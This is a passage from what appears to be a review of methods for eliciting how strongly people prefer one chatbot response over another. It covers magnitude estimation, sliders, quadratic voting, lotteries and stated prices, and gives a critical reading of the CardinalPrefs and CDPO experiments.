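### Stevens's magnitude estimation

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people how strong their sensations were. His *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (1958) describes two versions of this method, magnitude estimation. In one, the experimenter plays a tone and calls it 10, and listeners give later tones numbers in proportion, so a tone that sounds twice as loud gets 20. In the other, listeners choose their own starting number.

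The answers followed a power law:

S = k × Rⁿ

Here R is the strength of the stimulus, S is the sensation, and k depends on the units. The exponent n is about 0.3 for loudness and 3.5 for electric current applied to the fingers. Doubling the intensity of a sound therefore makes it seem about 1.2 times as loud, while doubling the current makes it feel 11 times as strong.

Doubling a stimulus always adds the same amount of sensation on Fechner's scale, but on Stevens's it always multiplies the sensation by the same factor. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law* gives an exponent of 1.45 for heaviness. With that exponent, weights of 200 and 400 grams feel 2.7 and 7.5 times as heavy as 100 grams, so the increase from 200 to 400 grams feels 2.7 times as large as the increase from 100 to 200.

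The two scales differ because Fechner assumed every just noticeable difference feels equally large. Stevens (1957), in *On the psychophysical law*, argues that these differences feel larger as the sensation gets stronger. His example uses sones, a unit of loudness in which 2 sones sound twice as loud as 1. Listeners would confuse tones of 100 and 101 sones more often than tones of 1 and 1.5 sones, although the louder pair is twice as far apart in loudness.

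This supports Thurstone's doubts about equal noise, which the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If noise grows in proportion to the sensation, choice frequencies measure ratios, so an improvement from 1 to 2 gets the same score gap as one from 2 to 4. Stevens found this pattern for qualities that come in amounts, such as loudness and weight. For pitch and position, just noticeable differences felt about equal. It isn't clear which group answer quality belongs to.

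Stevens's numbers are also open to doubt, because people may not use numbers in proportion to what they feel. *Reconciling Fechner and Stevens* (1989) reports that magnitude estimation typically gives exponents about twice as large as sorting the same stimuli into categories does. The article attributes this to people's overly expansive use of numbers and puts the true exponent halfway between Stevens's and Fechner's. In *On the difficulty to think in ratios* (2021), Mertens, Mertens and Lerche found that reversing a brightness scale, so that smaller numbers meant brighter, changed how extreme people's ratings were.

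Results for language are mixed. *A systematic comparison and reliability analysis of formal measures of sentence acceptability* found that ordinary ratings and a measure based on Thurstone's ideas were more stable than magnitude estimation and needed fewer people. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used a version of magnitude estimation in which crowdworkers judged five computer-written texts side by side, and reports more consistent ratings than with other methods. The side-by-side display may account for much of the improvement. The organizers then ranked the systems with TrueSkill, a method designed for games that uses only who beat whom, so the size of the differences between ratings didn't affect the ranking.

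### Sliders

With a slider, people can show how good they think a response is without choosing a number. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes how the 1,500 people who contributed to the PRISM dataset placed each response on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The computer recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it to avoid anchoring. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the scores averaged 65.1 with a standard deviation of 29.3. The dataset also marks the highest-scoring response as chosen, breaking ties at random, but this label doesn't record how much higher that response scored than the others.

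A fine scale doesn't guarantee equal steps. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) repeated Oswald's comparison of people's height ratings with their actual heights, and did the same for weight. It also reports people's own estimates of the size of each step on a life satisfaction scale. Both methods showed that people don't space the steps evenly. The spacing was somewhat less even for weight than for height, so a correction that works for a person's ratings on one subject might not work on another.

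Sliders also let people show how much better they think one option is than another. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) had people compare robot movements, either with a slider or with a choice that allowed "about equal". The reward function learned from slider answers was better at predicting answers held back from training. The advantage may be smaller for chatbots, because two long responses are harder to take in than two robot movements.

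### Point budgets and quadratic voting

Without a budget, a rater can score every improvement 100. A budget prevents this because points spent on one improvement can't be spent on another. In quadratic voting, people use a fixed number of credits to buy votes for or against each option. Casting v votes on one option costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and three cost 9.

The rising price is meant to make votes proportional to strength of preference. Suppose a rater has 40 credits and each vote on the dose correction is worth three times as much to her as a vote on the spelling fix. She does best by casting 6 votes for the dose correction (36 credits) and 2 for the spelling fix (4 credits). If every vote cost one credit, she would do best by spending all 40 on the dose correction. This reasoning comes from elections, where votes affect the outcome. People have no strict reason to follow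 it in a survey, where nothing depends on their votes.

Researchers have therefore tested whether votes predict what people do with money. Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) summarizes experiments that randomly assigned people to quadratic voting or Likert items, which are questions with a fixed set of ordered answers. In one, people said which social causes mattered to them and then decided how much of a possible $35 prize they would donate to a charity for each cause. Quadratic votes matched the donations better, especially with medium or large budgets. In a preliminary follow-up, neither a budget with a constant price per vote nor quadratic prices without a budget did significantly better than Likert items. The lab concludes that both features are necessary, but nonsignificant preliminary results are weak support for that. Splitting a prize among charities is also a budget task, so the comparison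 may have favored quadratic voting.

The largest test, *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024), randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to one of three ways of giving opinions on ten policies. One group answered Likert items, a second answered them and said how important each issue was to them personally, and a third spread 100 credits over the ten issues. Everyone could then give part of a $100 prize they might win to an advocacy group for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage, or change a gift to a stranger after learning the stranger's views.

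All three formats predicted behavior. For each, the researchers measured how much behavior differed between people at opposite ends of the scale. For donations about guns, this difference was 0.59 standard deviations larger with quadratic voting than with Likert items. On the later tasks, it was at least twice as large with quadratic voting. Adding the importance question to the Likert items increased the difference by at most half on those tasks, and the increase was never statistically significant.

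This is good evidence that votes separate people who care from people who merely agree, but the measure is biased toward quadratic voting. Anyone can choose "favor a great deal", while reaching the top of the vote scale took 49 of the 100 credits, so the people at the ends of the vote scale were a more committed group. A larger difference between the ends also doesn't mean better predictions for everyone in the middle. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that noise seems to have increased along with the signal. Quadratic voting also required a 90-second explanatory video, and 6% of people dropped out, compared with 1% for the other formats.

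Letting people put more votes on the issues they care about most can also change group decisions. Casella and Sanchez (2018), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, asked Californians about four ballot proposals. Compared with majority voting, quadratic voting raised overall welfare and let a minority with strong preferences win. Pooled comparisons give such a minority, like the students who need Pell Grants, no extra weight.

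A developer could show a rater ten pairs of responses, each from a different prompt, and let her spend credits on the improvements she thinks matter most. This would supply the comparison between prompts that standard datasets lack. However, the credits only show how improvements compare within one batch. Ten trivial fixes could receive as many credits as ten medical corrections, even though raters can leave credits unspent. Including the same two or three reference pairs in every batch would give the batches a common unit. Another drawback is that the rater would have to read twenty responses before spending any credits.

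### Choices between lotteries

Economists' standard way to get cardinal utilities is to offer people gambles, an approach that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on a formal basis in the 1940s. Suppose a rater likes the dose correction best, the spelling fix second and no change least. Give the dose correction a utility of 1 and no change a utility of 0. The developer then looks for the chance p that makes her indifferent between a certain spelling fix and a chance p of the dose correction. If she follows expected utility theory,

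utility of the spelling fix = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If p is 5%, the dose correction is worth 20 spelling fixes.

A language model is mathematically a kind of lottery. Whitfill and Slocum point out that it gives each response a probability on every prompt, just as a lottery gives each outcome a probability in every state of the world. A developer choosing between language models therefore needs utilities that explain choices between lotteries.

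But these utilities mix value with attitude to risk. If someone is indifferent between $40 and a 50% chance of $100, her utility for $40 is half her utility for $100. Choices between gambles can't show whether this is because $40 would give her half as much satisfaction or because she dislikes gambling. A dislike of risk in a single gamble may also be a poor guide for a chatbot that answers millions of prompts, since good and bad luck largely average out.

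People also break the rules of expected utility. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that 80% of people preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When they divided both chances by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. No set of utilities is consistent with one person making both choices, because dividing both chances by the same number can't change which gamble has the higher expected utility.

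People also tend to give small chances too much weight. On a curve that Tversky and Kahneman later fitted to choices about money, a 5% chance counts like 13%. A rater who weighted chances that way and was indifferent at 5% would value the dose correction at 7.6 spelling fixes, not 20. One usual remedy is to compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure thing, which avoids the special appeal of certainty. The other is to estimate how people weight chances and correct for it. Both require more questions for each improvement.

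### Asking what a better answer is worth

People can state a price more easily than a probability. To build their CardinalPrefs dataset, Whitfill and Slocum hired five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labeling experience, who judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Arena and Anthropic's data. For each pair, the raters picked the better response and stated the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. Their impression was that naming a price added 6% to 10% to the time for each item.

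Whitfill and Slocum train on prices by minimizing

loss = (g − w)²

where g is the score gap and w is the price. Suppose both gaps are currently 1, and a rater would pay 3 for the dose correction and 0.2 for the spelling fix. Training would widen the dose gap and narrow the spelling gap, whereas Bradley-Terry training on single labels would widen both. The researchers call the DPO version of this loss cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO).

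One of their examples of a high price is 6.34, for a full answer about data structures instead of the text "#NAME?". This is a spreadsheet error message, so the worse response was probably damaged in processing. An example of a low price is 0.13, for a more formal and informative description of the nuclear family. Both prices make sense, but choosing between a full answer and an error message is a very easy test.

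On held-out pairs, the squared difference between score gaps and prices was 56% smaller after training on prices than after training on binary labels. This comparison favors CDPO, because only CDPO was trained to predict prices. The binary model could have ranked the pairs by importance equally well and still done badly because all its gaps were too large. A fairer test would first multiply the binary model's gaps by the constant that best fits them to the prices. *ResponseRank* proposes a metric for this purpose, which measures how well a model has learned the sizes of differences separately from whether it gets the order right.

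Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley-Terry model because, across all pairs, they are more tightly bunched than a logistic curve and have fewer extreme values. But the model's logistic curve describes repeated judgments of one pair, not how prices vary from pair to pair. A dataset full of near-identical responses would have prices close to zero even if the model were right. CardinalPrefs can't properly test the model's curve, because only one rater judged each pair in the training data.

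### Do prices predict which model a rater wants?

In the most convincing experiment, Whitfill and Slocum had raters make the trade-offs themselves, using pairs of simple language models that differed on only three prompts. Raters chose the better response to each prompt, named a price for the improvement, and then said which model they preferred overall. With so few differences, DPO in effect picks the model that wins more prompts, while CDPO picks the one whose improvements have the higher total price.

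CDPO picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. They picked different models in only 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, with some overlap because either answer counted as right when the rater was indifferent. Excluding those ties, CDPO was right in 32 cases and DPO in 4.

Few experiments on elicitation formats test trade-offs directly, and this result is strong. It shows that a person's prices add up to something close to that person's overall judgment, but not that one rater's prices can be combined with another's. The same raters gave both kinds of answer, so some may have remembered their prices and chosen accordingly. The researchers also tried several designs in pilots and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which may have exaggerated the difference.

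### Training chatbots on prices

In a simulation, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the raters with a reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained one language model on the exact differences between scores (CDPO) and another only on which response scored higher (DPO). CDPO's average score was 50% higher than DPO's, and CDPO scored higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. They conclude that prices would be worth collecting even if they could afford only a tenth as many prices as comparisons. But the simulated prices contained no errors, so these results are closer to an upper limit on what prices could achieve.

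They then trained the same language model on the real CardinalPrefs data. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model favored the response the rater preferred.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
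| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better than DPO on expensive and important pairs and worse on style, as expected if raters pay little for style. However, guessing would score 50% in the first row, so neither model had learned much about which response raters prefer. The style figures could come from as few as nine pairs, with DPO getting six right and CDPO five. The difference on Arena Hard is about ten wins in 500 prompts and could be due to chance.

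The results also depend heavily on the penalty weight β, which was 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, CDPO was right on 65% of pairs and DPO on 50%. At 0.25, both were right on only 34%, much worse than guessing. CDPO was ahead on the price-weighted measure at all three settings, but such large swings in accuracy suggest that the training or the test was unstable.

### Known problems with stated prices

Economists have used stated prices for decades, mostly to value things that have no market, such as clean air. They have found several ways the answers go wrong.

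**Preference reversals.** In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had students choose between a likely small win and an unlikely large one, and later name a price for each bet. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the large, unlikely win every time they had chosen the small, likely one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979 but reproduced it with real money. The usual explanation is that people give more weight to the size of the prize when naming a price than when choosing, because the price and the prize are both in dollars. A rater might likewise prefer better advice about sleep to a tip that saves $50 in tax, but name a higher price for the tip. The standard remedy is to infer prices from choices, by asking the rater whether she would rather have the better answer or $1, then $2, and so on.

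**Insensitivity to scope.** In a survey from the early 1990s, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Each person saw only one quantity, and people are usually more sensitive to quantity when they see several. Researchers therefore test whether prices rise with quantity, and show people the full range of quantities before asking for a price. A developer could ask some raters to put a price on correcting one wrong dose and others on correcting ten. If the prices are about the same, they measure concern about wrong doses in general and can't be added up across prompts.

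People often say they would pay more than they actually do, which is called hypothetical bias. James Murphy and colleagues found in a 2005 meta-analysis that the median hypothetical price was 1.35 times the real one. Whitfill and Slocum cite this work to justify using hypothetical prices. If raters exaggerated every price by 35%, the trade-offs between prompts would stay the same. But raters may exaggerate more for some improvements, such as safety fixes they feel they ought to value, and this would distort the trade-offs.

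The standard remedy is a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak described in 1964. A person states the most they would pay, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated one, the person buys at the drawn price. Someone who overstates their maximum may pay more than the item is worth to them, and someone who understates it may miss a bargain, so people do best by stating their true maximum. The procedure is hard to apply to chatbot answers because a rater who has read the better answer has no reason to pay for it. A developer could instead sell access, for example by letting raters pay to have the better of two models answer their next fifty questions.

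**Differences in wealth.** A rich rater can name higher prices than a poor one who cares just as much. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, someone earning $100,000 would pay four times as much for the same benefit as someone earning $25,000. Economists sometimes correct for this by giving poorer people's dollars more weight. Researchers can also have raters state prices in something distributed more equally, such as time, or give everyone the same budget of tokens.

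Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each rater's prices by their standard deviation, so that everyone's prices have the same spread. This removes the effect of wealth, but it also removes real differences in how much raters care. It can distort prices even if all five raters have the same wealth and values, because each judged different pairs. A rater who happened to get many serious medical mistakes would have widely spread prices, and dividing by that spread would make each mistake look less important. If all five raters priced the same few hundred pairs, the researchers could adjust for wealth without this error.
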